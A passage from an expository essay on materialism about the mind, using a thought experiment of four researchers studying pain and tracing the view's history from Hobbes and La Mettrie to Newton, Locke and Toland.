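# Materialism about the mind as a belief, a method or an open question

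## Belief, method and suspended judgement about the mind

Materialism about the mind is the view that everything mental, from a toothache to a belief about tomorrow's weather, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. It is one answer to the mind-body problem, which arises because people have weight, shape and chemistry but also feelings and beliefs, and it is hard to see how these fit together. There were materialists in ancient India and Greece, but most Western philosophers held some form of the opposing view, dualism, until well into the modern era. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), materialism came to predominate only in the second half of the twentieth century. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 51.9 percent of professional philosophers accept or lean toward materialism and 32.1 percent reject or lean against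 it, based on a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed.

Materialism is a claim about what minds are. A person can study brains as a method for studying minds without accepting that claim.

### Four researchers and one experiment

Suppose four researchers share a laboratory and study pain. A volunteer lies in a brain scanner with a heated plate on one forearm. The plate warms to one of several temperatures for a few seconds, the volunteer rates the pain from 0 to 10, and the scanner records brain activity. After several hundred trials, the researchers look for activity that rises and falls with the ratings. On some days they give half the volunteers a painkiller to see whether the ratings and the activity drop together.

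The four agree about the design, the statistics and the results. They disagree about what pain is.

The materialist believes that pain is a brain process in the same way that lightning is an electrical discharge. The comparison comes from *Sensations and Brain Processes* (Smart, 1959), an early statement of the view. The flash and the discharge are one thing rather than two things that occur together, and people could talk about lightning before anyone knew what it was.

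Her dualist colleague thinks that pain is not physical. In his view, laws of nature tie each kind of pain to a kind of brain process, so that the same process always comes with the same pain, but a list of every physical event in the volunteer's body would still leave out the pain.

The agnostic has listened to both of them and withholds judgement. She thinks one of them is probably right but does not know which. The doubter, the last of the four, thinks the dispute has no clear content. He does not know what the others mean by "physical" and suspects that they do not know either, so he sees nothing to withhold judgement about.

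It is hard to tell from experiments on consciousness whether the researchers are materialists or dualists. *The measurement of consciousness* describes the usual procedure: researchers measure consciousness through people's reports, measure the physical world, and look for physical structures that correlate with conscious states. On the paper's reading, this procedure requires no prior commitment to physicalism. It does require assumptions, for instance that what volunteers feel does not vary independently of what they report, but materialists and dualists both need that one.

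The volunteers also take no position on materialism when they report their pain. On Smart's analysis, a person who reports an experience says that something is going on without saying what sort of thing it is. A volunteer who presses 7 is reporting that it hurts a good deal, which leaves open whether the pain is a process in her brain.

The visitor might hope to learn more from the published paper, which is likely to include the word "correlate". Smart disliked the word here because nothing can be correlated with itself, so talk of correlation suggests that the pain is something over and above the brain process. But the four have correlated ratings with scanner readings, which are two different things on anyone's view, so a materialist can sign the paper without contradicting materialism.

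How far this goes depends on what kind of dualist works in the laboratory. An epiphenomenalist holds that brain processes produce pains but that pains have no influence on the brain, so he expects every neuron to behave just as the materialist expects. Smart thought that "no conceivable experiment" could decide between these two views. A dualist who thinks that the mind also acts on the brain might expect a good enough recording to show neural events that physical causes do not fully explain. U. T. Place, the psychologist and philosopher whose work Smart was building on, argued in *Materialism as a scientific hypothesis* (1970) that Smart was only partly right, and that the choice between materialism and its rivals was not wholly beyond the reach of evidence. The laboratory example requires only the weaker claim that ordinary pain experiments, like the one with the heated plate, look the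 same whichever of the four is running them.

Actual neuroscience seems to be mixed in much this way. The distinguished neuroscientists Charles Sherrington, Wilder Penfield and John Eccles defended dualism in the second half of the twentieth century. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaire answers from 2,657 researchers whose addresses had appeared in neuroscience journals. About 64 percent agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain. About 37 percent agreed with the dualist statement that a human being consists of a physical reality and a mental one which somehow interact. About 43 percent agreed that mental activity is not entirely reducible to the functioning of the nervous system. Respondents could agree with several statements, and because the first and third figures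 add up to more than 100 percent, some people must have agreed, at least partially, both that the mental reduces to the brain and that it does not.

The percentages are a poor guide to the profession as a whole, because only 1.39 percent of those who received the invitation responded, and people who already cared about the question were probably more likely to do so. The survey does show that people with each of these views work in the field. Navarro-Peña and colleagues note that trying to understand the mind through brain processes, as a "methodological stance", is compatible with a wide range of positions. They also suspect that philosophical beliefs influence which research people pursue, and they found that an outlook combining reductionism with optimism about neuroscience was stronger among molecular and cellular neuroscientists. The visitor might therefore guess something about a researcher's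 views from their choice of field, but this wouldn't help to distinguish between four people who have already chosen the same experiment.

### The main terms

The words for these positions have loose everyday uses, and several of them sound alike.

Materialism is the thesis that everything, minds included, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. "Physicalism" is a newer word with a different history, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) and many philosophers use the two terms interchangeably for present-day views. A materialist can accept that pains, promises and law courts exist, and hold that they too are physical or stand in some suitably close relation to the physical. On one common formulation, called supervenience, nothing could differ mentally unless something also differed physically.

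Dualism is the view that minds, or some mental properties, are not physical. A substance dualist believes that the volunteer in the scanner has a non-physical part, a mind or soul, that feels the heat. A property dualist believes that the volunteer is a wholly physical organism but has at least one non-physical property, the painfulness of its pain. The dualist in the laboratory could be either kind. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 22 percent of the philosophers who answered a question about consciousness accepted or leaned toward dualism. The question did not distinguish between the two kinds.

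Panpsychism is the view that mentality is a basic feature of the world and found throughout it. A panpsychist might hold, for example, that an electron has an extremely simple mental property, and that human pain derives from vast numbers of such properties combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* presents the view as a middle way between physicalism and dualism. In the same survey question, 7.5 percent of respondents favoured it. Nobody in the laboratory holds this view, but a panpsychist could join the team and follow the same protocol.

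In these debates, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like for it to be in a certain state, such as having a burnt forearm. Presumably there is nothing it is like to be a heated plate or a patient under deep general anaesthetic. A creature can be conscious in this sense without thinking about itself or being able to describe what it feels.

The two remaining terms both contain the word "naturalism", which has no very precise meaning in contemporary philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). It helps to distinguish naturalism as a policy from naturalism as a thesis.

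Methodological naturalism is the policy of studying a subject by scientific methods, whatever the subject turns out to be. Researchers who apply it to the mind use controlled stimuli, ratings and recordings, and try to repeat their results. All four researchers follow this policy in all their work.

Metaphysical naturalism is the thesis that nothing supernatural exists, such as gods, ghosts or miracles. Some philosophers use the term so strictly that it means nearly the same thing as materialism. Others use it more broadly, so that a naturalist can be a dualist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* lists David Chalmers, who holds that consciousness is not physical, among the philosophers who use it this way. In the later nineteenth century, many scientists still believed in mental forces distinct from the physical ones, and an extensive debate about the conservation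 of energy led many to conclude that any such forces must obey strict laws. A force of that sort would be non-physical but as much a part of nature as magnetism. The laboratory's dualist can accept metaphysical naturalism in the broad sense, and usually will, because his pains come and go according to laws.

Following methodological naturalism as a policy does not logically oblige anyone to accept metaphysical naturalism. *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000) grants this, but goes on to defend a looser connection between the two. It was written in reply to critics who said that science presupposes a naturalistic metaphysics. The policy is even further from requiring materialism if a dualist can be a metaphysical naturalist.

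### Not knowing how, and not knowing whether

A materialist and an agnostic might both say "We don't know how the brain gives rise to pain," but they would be reporting different states of mind.

The materialist accepts that pain is physical but is agnostic about how the physical gives rise to it. Smart was in this position. Many brain processes go on without anyone feeling anything, and he wrote that what distinguishes them from the processes that are experiences was "at present unknown". He guessed that it might partly be the difference between perception and mere reception, but he did not treat the gap in his knowledge as a reason to stop being a materialist.

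The agnostic in the laboratory has not decided whether materialism is true, so she leaves open whether pain is physical at all. The Sceptics of ancient Greece similarly tried to suspend judgement about the nature of the soul, among many other things.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that scientists had a complete account of which activity goes with which pain in every kind of creature, down to the single cell. That would end Smart's ignorance, or most of it. The agnostic could believe the whole account and still not know whether the pain is that activity or something the activity causes, which is what she wanted to know.

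People can hold any view of the mind and still be agnostic about the details, which is part of why this agnosticism gets mistaken for neutrality. A dualist may admit that he cannot yet state the laws that connect pain to the brain, and a panpsychist may be unable to explain how simple mental properties combine.

The neuroscientists' survey suggests that many people believe the thesis while doubting or not knowing the details. Respondents estimated, on average, that science understands about 32 percent of the brain. While 64 percent agreed that the mental reduces to the brain, only 38 percent agreed that neuroscience can explain, or will one day explain, why there is subjective experience. So at least roughly a quarter of the sample accepted the reduction without agreeing that neuroscience would explain experience. Some of them may not have considered the two answers together, but the combination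 is not odd in itself, since it is a less optimistic version of Smart's position.

Being agnostic about materialism is also different from being modest about it. An agnostic has not decided whether it is true, while a modest materialist accepts it but admits that she may be wrong, as a doctor can settle on a diagnosis and still order another test. Smart, for example, called his own view a hypothesis, and "a very plausible one". The 51.9 percent of philosophers who favour physicalism include some who only lean toward it.

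The doubter's case is different again, because he questions what the thesis means. The encyclopedia's entry on physicalism separates an interpretation question (what would it mean for everything to be physical?) from a truth question (is everything physical?). The doubter is stuck on the first question, whereas the agnostic thinks she understands the claim well enough but cannot decide whether it is true. The doubter has predecessors in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active before the Second World War, whose official doctrine was that metaphysics is nonsense. PhilPapers, which ran the philosophers' survey, accepted "agnostic" and "too unclear to answer" as separate replies. However, it gave both the same neutral score of 50 out of 100 when computing averages, and its main published table includes both in the 15.9 percent marked "other", together with people who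 had some further view of their own.

### What the materialist has taken on

Of the four, the materialist claims the most, but it is still not obvious how much she claims. She believes that pain is a brain process, but materialism is a thesis about everything, and one can accept it without holding that every mental state is identical with some brain state. Saying what a materialist is committed to requires settling what makes something physical and how everything else must be related to the physical.

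A materialist cannot say what makes one brain process a pain and another not an experience at all, and she may have to leave much more open. If she keeps adding "but I do not know how", at some point she may no longer be asserting anything a dualist would deny. Whether her commitment survives her ignorance depends on where that point lies.

The last question is whether "materialism" always means the same thing. Historians count Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, as a materialist, although the word entered English only towards the end of his century. He helped revive a position like that of the Greek atomist Democritus, who is traditionally credited with saying that everything is atoms and void. Newton's physics then added forces such as gravity, which are neither. According to the encyclopedia's entry on physicalism, any later materialist must therefore hold a different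 thesis from Democritus. The materialist in the laboratory works with magnetic fields every day, so when she says that pain is physical, she may not mean what Hobbes meant.

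## Mechanist materialism from Hobbes to La Mettrie

Hobbes treated sensations as physical, by which he meant that they are movements. On his view, a heated plate sets the skin in motion, the motion travels inwards, and the pain is more motion deeper in the body. He could be this specific because he had a definite idea of what matter is and what it can do. Many of his contemporaries shared that idea, including some who were not materialists about the mind.

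### Matter and motion

The idea belonged to mechanism, the view that natural events come about through the size, shape, motion and contact of parts of matter. According to a strict mechanist, one piece of matter can affect another only by pushing it, so anything that looks like action at a distance must result from unnoticed pushes. The French philosopher René Descartes, for instance, explained magnets by streams of tiny screw-shaped particles passing through the iron.

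Mechanists argued against the followers of Aristotle who taught in the universities. In *Of Imagination*, the second chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes made fun of the theory that heavy bodies fall because they have an appetite for rest, since it implies that a stone knows what is good for it. He thought that a body at rest stays at rest until something moves it, and that a moving body keeps moving until something gets in its way, both because "nothing can change itself".

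One can accept this picture of matter without being a materialist about minds. Descartes was a mechanist about bodies and regarded animals and the human body as machines. But he held that the human mind is a different kind of thing, which thinks and takes up no space. Duncan (2016), in *Materialism and the Activity of Matter in Seventeenth-Century European Philosophy*, notes that Descartes came close to making the inability to think part of the nature of matter. Hobbes explained perception entirely in terms of bodies. Descartes could follow the motion from a flame through the eye and along the nerve to the brain, much as Hobbes did, and still insist that "it is the soul which has sensory perceptions, and not the body".

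### Hobbes's account of sensation

According to a University of St Andrews biography, Hobbes once heard a group of scholars talk about what makes people sense things. When someone asked with contempt what sensation actually was, nobody had an answer, which astonished Hobbes. He gave a short version of his own answer in *Of Sense*, the first chapter of *Leviathan*.

In Hobbes's account, when a woman hears a church bell, the bell pushes the air around it, and that air pushes the air further out, until the pressure reaches her ear. Nerves and membranes carry the pressure inwards to the brain and the heart. The heart pushes back, and Hobbes calls this resistance a "counterpressure" or "endeavour". Because the push goes outwards, the woman seems to hear something outside herself. People call this seeming "sense". It is a sound for the ear, a light or a colour for the eye, and a smell for the nostril.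 Touch and taste work the same way, except that the object presses on the body directly.

On Hobbes's account, a ringing bell contains motion but no sound, and it produces only motion in the person who hears it, because "motion produceth nothing but motion". He pointed out that people see light when struck in the eye and hear a din when they press on their ears, although there is no lamp or bell. He also noted that with mirrors and echoes, the appearance is in one place and the object in another, which he thought could not happen if colours and sounds were in the objects. These observations are fairly good evidence that colours and sounds, as people experience them, depend on the perceiver. But Descartes could accept them all, because they do not show that the appearance is itself a motion. To show that, Hobbes needed the principle that motion produces only motion, which a dualist has no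 reason to grant.

Hobbes treated pain a little differently. In his account, when something burns the arm, the pain comes from the motion that runs inwards to the heart and interferes with the circulation of the blood. Motion that helps the circulation is pleasure. Because the push is inwards this time, the pain seems to be inside the body, and people locate it at its cause, the burn.

Hobbes explained much of the rest of the mind as motion too. Just as waves keep rolling after the wind drops, the motion in the woman's body continues for a while after the bell stops. Hobbes called this remaining motion imagination and defined it as "decaying sense". In a waking person it grows faint mainly because newer motions obscure it, as the sun hides the stars by day. The parts of the body that moved also wear away with time, so a person who remembers a city has usually forgotten many of its streets.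 Memory is the same thing as imagination, but people say "memory" when they want to stress that the sense is old. Someone who combines the remembered shape of a man with that of a horse imagines a centaur.

The theory also covers dreams. A sleeper's sense organs are too numb to pass on new motions, so the old ones have no competition and the dream is vivid. Hobbes thought that causes could run in both directions. Anger heats parts of the body when a person is awake, and if the same parts overheat during sleep, the brain imagines an enemy. Dogs share even understanding with people, in the sense of what words call up in the imagination, since a dog can learn its master's call. Humans can think general thoughts because they have language, but as Duncan explains, Hobbes did not believe that this required anything beyond the motions of bodily parts.

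The weak point in Hobbes's account is the last step, from the push in the heart to the appearance. Duncan finds Hobbes imprecise about how the appearance depends on the push. Tapper, in *Materialism*, complains that Hobbes does not discuss what happens when the motions reach the brain. This is slightly unfair, because Hobbes does say that they continue to the heart, but he never explains why a push there should be experienced as, for example, the sound of a bell.

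It is also unclear why only animals should have sensations, when a wall pushes back against a hand. Leibniz remarked that Hobbes "explains feeling by reaction, like that of an inflated balloon" (Duncan 2008, *Leibniz's on Hobbes’s Materialism*). Hobbes had already admitted that if sensation were only reaction, he could not see how to refute the philosophers who believed that all bodies have it. His answer was that animals have organs that keep the motion going, so they can remember one appearance and compare it with the next. A lifeless body might have some sort of appearance while the pressure lasted, but it would retain nothing, so Hobbes did not count this as sense. He said much the same of a man who could do nothing but look at one unchanging thing. This is a reason for denying that balloons perceive anything, but it does not explain why there would be even a momentary appearance.

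### Why Hobbes rejected immaterial substances

Hobbes thought the idea of an immaterial soul was a contradiction, although a person could accept most of this theory of sensation and still believe in such souls. In *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, the third part of *Leviathan*, he defined a body as something that fills a place and does not depend on the imagination. In his view, the universe is the collection of all bodies, so every real part of it is a body. "Substance" is only another name for a body, which people use when they think of it as able to change, for example from hot to cold. "Incorporeal substance" therefore makes no more sense than "incorporeal body".

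Hobbes thought that some spirits were thin, invisible bodies, like the wind, and that others were images in the brain. In some later work he described God as a "spirit corporeal". But he found the idea of a spirit without size or place absurd. In *Of the Kingdome of Darknesse*, the fourth part of *Leviathan*, he asked how such a spirit, and the clothes it appeared in, could walk around a churchyard at night.

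The argument from definitions will not move anyone who uses the words differently. Descartes meant by a created substance something that needs only God's help to exist, and he saw no reason why it should have to fill a place. Leibniz wondered why Hobbes was a materialist, and he thought he had found a more interesting argument in Hobbes's work. In the reconstruction by Duncan, it goes roughly like this:

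1. We can explain something through the imagination only if it is a body.
2. We have no other way of explaining things.
3. If we cannot explain a supposed thing, we should deny that it exists.
4. So nothing exists except bodies.

The argument depends on Hobbes's belief that all ideas are images. Nobody can form an image of a thing with no size or shape, so on this theory nobody can think about an immaterial soul. Leibniz replied that people understand many things they cannot picture, and that wanting to picture the soul is like wanting to hear a colour. Even if Hobbes was right about ideas, it is not obvious that the world contains only what people can think about. Hobbes himself seems to have made an exception for God. In *Leviathan* he held that we know God exists, as the cause of the universe, but have no idea of what God is like.

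### Whether passive matter can think

Other critics thought that Hobbes had the wrong sort of material for making a mind. A thing is active, in the sense they had in mind, if it can start a motion or some other change. It is passive if it can only receive motion and pass it on. Duncan finds an argument of the following kind in several philosophers of the period, and calls it the Activity Argument:

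1. A mind is active, because thinking is an activity.
2. Matter is passive, and so is each individual body.
3. Passive parts cannot add up to an active whole.
4. So bodies cannot add up to a mind.

Ralph Cudworth, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued in 1678 that a body cannot even move itself, so it can hardly direct its own movements. Leibniz argued similarly in 1710 that perception "consists in some action" and that bare matter therefore cannot account for it.

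Hobbes could not easily reply that matter is active, since he held that nothing can change itself. Henry More, another of his critics at Cambridge, accepted this principle and inferred that spirits must set matter moving.

A Hobbesian might instead argue that passive parts can sometimes make an active whole. The English freethinker Anthony Collins made a similar argument about thought in a debate with the theologian Samuel Clarke in 1707 and 1708. He argued that a rose's smell is more than the sum of what its parts can do separately, and that a brain might have thoughts in the same way. Most contemporaries believed that Clarke had won. Collins was surely right that wholes can have properties that their parts lack, but activity seems harder to explain this way. If every part of a machine moves only when something pushes it, it is difficult to see how any arrangement of the parts could start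 moving without a push.

Hobbes's best reply is probably to deny that thinking is active in this sense. Duncan observes that Hobbes often seems inclined to treat minds as one more part of the mechanical world. When the woman hears the bell, her heart pushes back, but that push has causes of its own. A Hobbesian can say the same about her decision to go to church. She may feel that the decision began with her, but the motions that led to it began long before she was born. This reply rules out the kind of free will that requires people to begin new chains of events, which Hobbes was happy to give up and Cudworth was not.

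Other philosophers gave up the idea that matter is passive. Pierre Gassendi, the French priest who revived ancient atomism, believed that atoms have an internal power of motion. The materialists Margaret Cavendish and John Toland also thought that matter is active. John Locke suggested instead that God might add the power of thought to matter, in which case God could presumably add activity too. Leibniz himself held that bodies contain an active force, so his argument applies only to matter as Hobbes and Descartes conceived of it.

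In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz raised another objection. He imagined a machine whose structure enables it to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. He believed that the person would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a perception.

A Hobbesian can answer that the visitor to Leibniz's mill may be looking at a perception without recognising it, as someone might watch an electrical discharge without knowing that it was lightning. This seems right, because if a perception is a motion, it will look like one from the outside, and her failure to find anything else proves very little. But Leibniz was also asking for an explanation. A physicist can explain why an electrical discharge produces a flash and a bang, whereas Hobbes could not explain why the motions in the mill should amount to hearing or seeing.

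### La Mettrie's machine and d'Holbach's universe

The best-known work of mechanist materialism is *L'Homme-Machine*, or *Man a Machine* (1748), by the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie. He had already fled France after mocking prominent doctors in print, and he later had to leave the Netherlands too. He then moved to the court of Frederick II of Prussia, where he died in 1751.

La Mettrie relied on medicine much more than on definitions of substance. He described how fever, opium and coffee alter a person's thoughts, which suggested to him that thoughts depend on the state of the body. He also described how muscles contract when pricked after death, and how a frog's heart can keep beating for an hour or more outside the frog. These cases counted against the view that flesh needs a soul to move it. He concluded that "soul" is an empty word unless it means the part of us that thinks,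 and that living bodies need only the slightest principle of movement to feel, think and repent.

The effects of opium and fever are no more decisive than the experiment with the heated plate, since a dualist can expect them too. The frog's heart is better evidence, but only against the view, which Descartes did not hold, that a soul has to drive every movement in an animal.

Wolfe (2023), in *Atheist Therapy*, describes La Mettrie as a medical materialist, who thought that doctors were better placed than philosophers or theologians to say how soul and body are related. La Mettrie often said that his subject was the living body, not the essence of matter. A doctor could take a similar approach without being a materialist. In 1747 the physician Jerome Gaub argued in a lecture in Leiden that the metaphysical distinction between mind and body is irrelevant to medical practice. La Mettrie, who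 claimed to have attended, praised the lecture. Gaub was appalled, and in 1763 he published a short essay against "a little Frenchman" and his "mechanical man". Gaub had recommended a way of practising medicine, which La Mettrie had taken as support for a theory of what the soul is.

Baron d'Holbach, a German-born nobleman who lived in Paris, set out in his *System of Nature* (1770) to describe the whole universe, which he thought "offers us everywhere just matter and motion". According to Wolfe's *Materialism*, he wanted to trace all causes back to physical ones. His view resembles Hobbes's, except that he believed motion belongs to the essence of matter. Since matter then needs no outside cause to set it moving, d'Holbach could reject the step of the Activity Argument that Hobbes had to accept.

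### How well the word "mechanist" fits

Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and many later scholars called La Mettrie a mechanistic materialist. Wolfe calls this "a glaring error". He argues that La Mettrie never reduces the properties of living bodies to those of basic mechanical matter, because the matter in La Mettrie's books is already alive. He adds that La Mettrie makes no significant use of comparisons with clocks or pulleys, and does not simply add complexity to Descartes's animal-machines until he reaches human beings. On this reading, La Mettrie uses "machine" to mean an organism whose instincts, feelings and appetites determine what it does.

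Other specialists disagree. The historian Olivier Bloch emphasised the book's title and La Mettrie's professed debt to Herman Boerhaave, the Dutch physician who explained the body in mechanical terms. Jacques Roger thought that La Mettrie wanted to remain a mechanist, and that this kept him from openly attributing motion and feeling to matter. Roger added that La Mettrie had to be inconsistent about animal instinct, because there he credited the smallest parts of the animal with a force of their own.

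Wolfe puts part of his case too strongly. In *Man a Machine*, La Mettrie says that the body is a clock, with fresh nourishment as its clockmaker, and that a human being differs from an ape as a very elaborate timepiece differs from an ordinary watch. But a clock does not feed itself, and these comparisons do not commit him to explaining life by how lifeless parts are shaped and push one another. If a mechanist is someone who attempts this, Hobbes was one and La Mettrie probably was not. "Mechanist" suits La Mettrie better if it only means someone who thinks the body works through its own organisation, without an immaterial soul to run it.

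The label "mechanist" suits some of La Mettrie's contemporaries even less than it suits him. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, a French mathematician who also wrote about heredity, attributed desire, instinct and memory to the smallest parts of living matter, which he called molecules. To explain how an embryo forms, he suggested that these particles remember where they belong, a view that seems close to panpsychism. Denis Diderot, the editor of the great French *Encyclopédie*, objected that memory and thought belong to the organised whole and not to its particles, but he was willing to make sensitivity a universal property of matter. He also thought that comparing an animal to a watch missed the enormous difference between a metal watch and "a sensing, living watch". Because Diderot could start with matter that was already sensitive, at least to some degree, he had less to explain about where feeling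 comes from than Hobbes, who started with matter that feels nothing. But he still had to explain how a multitude of sensitive parts could form a single thinking animal.

Some early materialists believed that the soul exists but is material and mortal. Wolfe and van Esveld trace a line of such authors in *The Material Soul*. The idea goes back to Epicurus and his Roman follower Lucretius. Gassendi wrote of a soul made of very fine material, like the "flower" of matter. The Paris physician Guillaume Lamy presented a similar theory in anatomical terms in the 1670s. The anonymous author of *L'Âme matérielle* (*The Material Soul*), a manuscript that circulated secretly from about 1725, borrowed from Lucretius the comparison that the soul is to the body "as scent is to incense": the scent is real and material but does not outlast the incense.

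This strategy differs from the one Hobbes used to explain sensation. He explained hearing by what ordinary parts of the body do when something pushes them, while these writers looked for a special substance that feels and thinks, such as the finest part of the blood. La Mettrie wavered, saying in some texts that there is no soul and in others that there is one but it is material.

### "Materialist" as an accusation

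Few of these people would have called themselves materialists. According to Wolfe, the word entered English philosophy in 1668, when Henry More, who was not a materialist himself, listed a "young, witty, and well moralised Materialist" among the characters in a dialogue. Cudworth preferred "Corporealists" and said the term covered all atheists. Leibniz is usually credited with introducing "materialist" into French around 1700, although it appears in secret manuscripts from the 1670s. For decades the word was mainly an insult, like "atheist" or "Hobbist". Wolfe names La Mettrie, writing in the mid-eighteenth century, as the first philosopher to call himself a materialist.

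An accusation of materialism could be dangerous, so it is hard to know what some authors believed. D'Holbach published the *System of Nature* under the name of a man who had been dead for ten years. Others denied being materialists but wrote things that materialists found very useful. The English physician David Hartley explained sensations by tiny vibrations in the nerves and brain, but denied that he was giving matter the power to sense. He may well have been sincere, since a dualist can believe in the vibrations, but an author in his position had reason to deny it even if he wasn't.

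People feared most for the immortal soul. If a person's thoughts are motions in her body, it is hard to see how they could continue after the body decays. Descartes wanted to show that the mind is immaterial partly because this would allow for an afterlife. Materialism also seemed to threaten the special place of human beings, since the same theory would apply to animals. Descartes could distinguish people from animals by attributing immaterial souls only to people, but then he had trouble explaining why a dog seems to feel pain.

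Critics believed that materialism about the mind would lead to atheism, because if matter could move and think without help, nature might not need a creator or governor. The chemist Robert Boyle left money in his will for lectures defending Christianity, and Richard Bentley gave one of the first, *Matter and Motion Cannot Think*, in 1692. Materialism does not strictly imply atheism. Hobbes, for example, believed in a corporeal God. Leibniz accepted that Hobbes believed in God, but thought Hobbes's principles should have made him an atheist. At the end of the eighteenth century Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister, was both a materialist and a Christian, and thought the two positions supported each other.

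The worry about morals came from the same account of decisions that Hobbes used to answer Cudworth. If all our choices are motions with earlier causes, praise and blame may seem pointless. *L'Âme matérielle* accepts much of this and says that happiness, wisdom and freedom depend on motions in the body that nobody controls. La Mettrie drew conclusions about pleasure and remorse in his *Discourse on Happiness*, which caused an immense scandal. Wolfe suggests that this book did more than *Man a Machine* to drive him out of the Netherlands.

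Hobbes had moral and political worries of his own about the belief in souls separate from bodies. He thought that priests used it to frighten people out of obeying the law, as farmers frighten birds with "an empty doublet, a hat, and a crooked stick". The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet did not believe that the soul is material, but the possibility did not alarm him. He said that if someone proved it, people should admire the power that had made matter able to think.

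## How the idea of matter changed after Newton

By the time Bonnet wrote this, in the second half of the eighteenth century, it was no longer clear what powers matter had. Hobbes and Descartes had thought that bodies affect one another only by pushing. In the *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton described a force that did not seem to work by pushing.

### Gravity without contact

According to Newton, every body in the universe attracts every other. The attraction is proportional to each of the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance, so if a planet were twice as far from the sun, the sun would pull it a quarter as strongly. Newton used this one law to explain the orbits of the planets, the tides and the fall of a stone.

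Mechanists had trouble explaining gravity because the sun does not touch the earth. They could suppose that an invisible fluid pushes the planets, as Descartes had when he imagined a whirlpool of fine matter carrying them round. But gravity does not behave much like a push. Wind pushes harder on a sheet of lead than on the same lead rolled into a ball, because the sheet has more surface, yet both weigh the same because weight depends on the amount of lead. A fluid thick enough to move the planets would presumably also slow them down.

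Followers of Descartes called Newton's attraction an "occult quality", meaning a hidden power with a name but no explanation. To a mechanist, stones with an attraction to the earth sounded little better than the stones with an appetite for rest that Hobbes had mocked. Leibniz, though not a Cartesian, made the same complaint. *Locke's Metaphysics and Newtonian Metaphysics* (Downing, 2014) quotes him wondering what would stop the Aristotelians from explaining everything by "faculties" if Newton's supporters could appeal to attraction at a distance.

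Newton partly agreed with his critics. In January 1693 he asked Richard Bentley, the lecturer who had argued that matter cannot think, not to describe him as believing that gravity is essential to matter. He wrote in a letter quoted by Merz (1906) that the cause of gravity "is what I do not pretend to know". In a later letter he called it absurd to suppose that one body could act on another through empty space with nothing to carry the force. He thought that something must cause gravity by acting constantly and according to laws, but he left readers to decide whether it was material.

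Newton therefore had an extremely successful law and no mechanism for it. Materialists could still believe that the mind was part of the natural world, but they could no longer be confident that everything in nature happens by contact, unless they expected someone to find the missing fluid. Many opponents of materialism had argued that matter cannot think because it can only push and be pushed, and they could no longer be sure of that premise either.

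### Locke on matter that might think

Newton changed John Locke's mind about matter. As Downing recounts, Locke had written in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that bodies act by impulse "and nothing else", but he withdrew this in the late 1690s in a public exchange with Edward Stillingfleet, the bishop of Worcester. Newton's book had convinced him that it was too bold to limit God's power by what he himself could conceive, and he promised to correct the next edition of the *Essay*. He told the bishop that gravity showed there is something in matter that we do not understand.

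The two men were also arguing about whether matter could think. Locke had said in the *Essay* that we have ideas of matter and thinking, but may never find out whether a purely material thing thinks. He thought God might have given some suitably arranged matter the power to think, or might have joined an immaterial thinking substance to it. He found these two possibilities about equally hard to understand.

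One of Locke's reasons concerned pain. As far as we can conceive, he said, a body can only strike another body and motion can only produce motion, yet a burn causes pain. Hobbes had started from nearly the same principle and inferred that pain must be a motion, whereas Locke inferred that our ideas of body are incomplete. Even a dualist has to admit that God has made pain follow certain motions in a way that nobody understands, and so has no good reason to deny that God could produce the pain in the body itself instead of in an immaterial soul.

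This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to know that matter cannot think. It gives no reason to believe that matter does think, because it relies on our ignorance of what matter and thinking are, and that ignorance is compatible with either answer. Locke said that he was speaking of knowledge and not of probability, and he thought it highly probable that the thing that thinks in us is immaterial. He also held that God could not be material.

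Locke also warned against adopting a view just because the alternative is hard to conceive. A person who finds it inconceivable that extended matter should feel anything may conclude that the soul is immaterial. But it is just as hard to conceive of something that exists without extension, and if she had started from that difficulty, she would have become a materialist. Locke thought that religion and morality did not depend on settling the question, since a God who had made us conscious once could do it again after death. Of the four researchers in the pain laboratory, he most resembles the agnostic, although he leaned towards dualism.

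Locke wrote that God might "superadd" thought to matter, and scholars disagree about what he meant. Leibniz took him to mean that God could give a thing a power that its nature does nothing to support. He objected that such a power would be a perpetual miracle, because a thing's natural qualities must arise from its nature in a way that someone who knew enough could understand, as shapes arise from the limits of extended things.

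Downing thinks that Leibniz misread Locke, as many others have since. On her interpretation of Locke, God would give some bodies a richer nature than size, shape, solidity and motion, and their thinking would result from that nature. Her best evidence is Locke's reaction to gravity. If he had believed that God could attach any power to any body, he would have had no reason to conclude from Newton's discovery that he had misunderstood matter. She admits that some of Locke's wording favours the other reading.

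Which of them is right is important because materialism might require more than matter that thinks. If God attached thoughts to a brain, with no basis in what the brain is, the result would be much like property dualism. If the thoughts came from the brain's hidden nature, a materialist could reasonably call this materialism, but she would not know what sort of matter she was talking about.

Locke's suggestion dominated the discussion for most of the next century. According to Tapper, the debate was mainly about whether thinking matter involved a contradiction, and only secondarily about whether materialism was true. Collins and Hartley both defended the coherence of thinking matter. A minor author, probably called Samuel Strutt, went further in 1732 and argued that the mind must be material because all our ideas of substance come from matter.

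### Toland's active matter

Locke had said that matter might have unknown powers. The Irish freethinker John Toland went further in "Motion essential to Matter", the fifth of his *Letters to Serena* (1704). He argued that matter is necessarily active, just as it is necessarily extended and solid.

Duncan (2009), in *Toland, Leibniz, and Active Matter*, finds a short argument at the centre of the letter. The argument is that nobody can conceive of matter without some action of its own or some effect of such action, and that whatever is inconceivable in the relevant sense is impossible, so matter is necessarily active.

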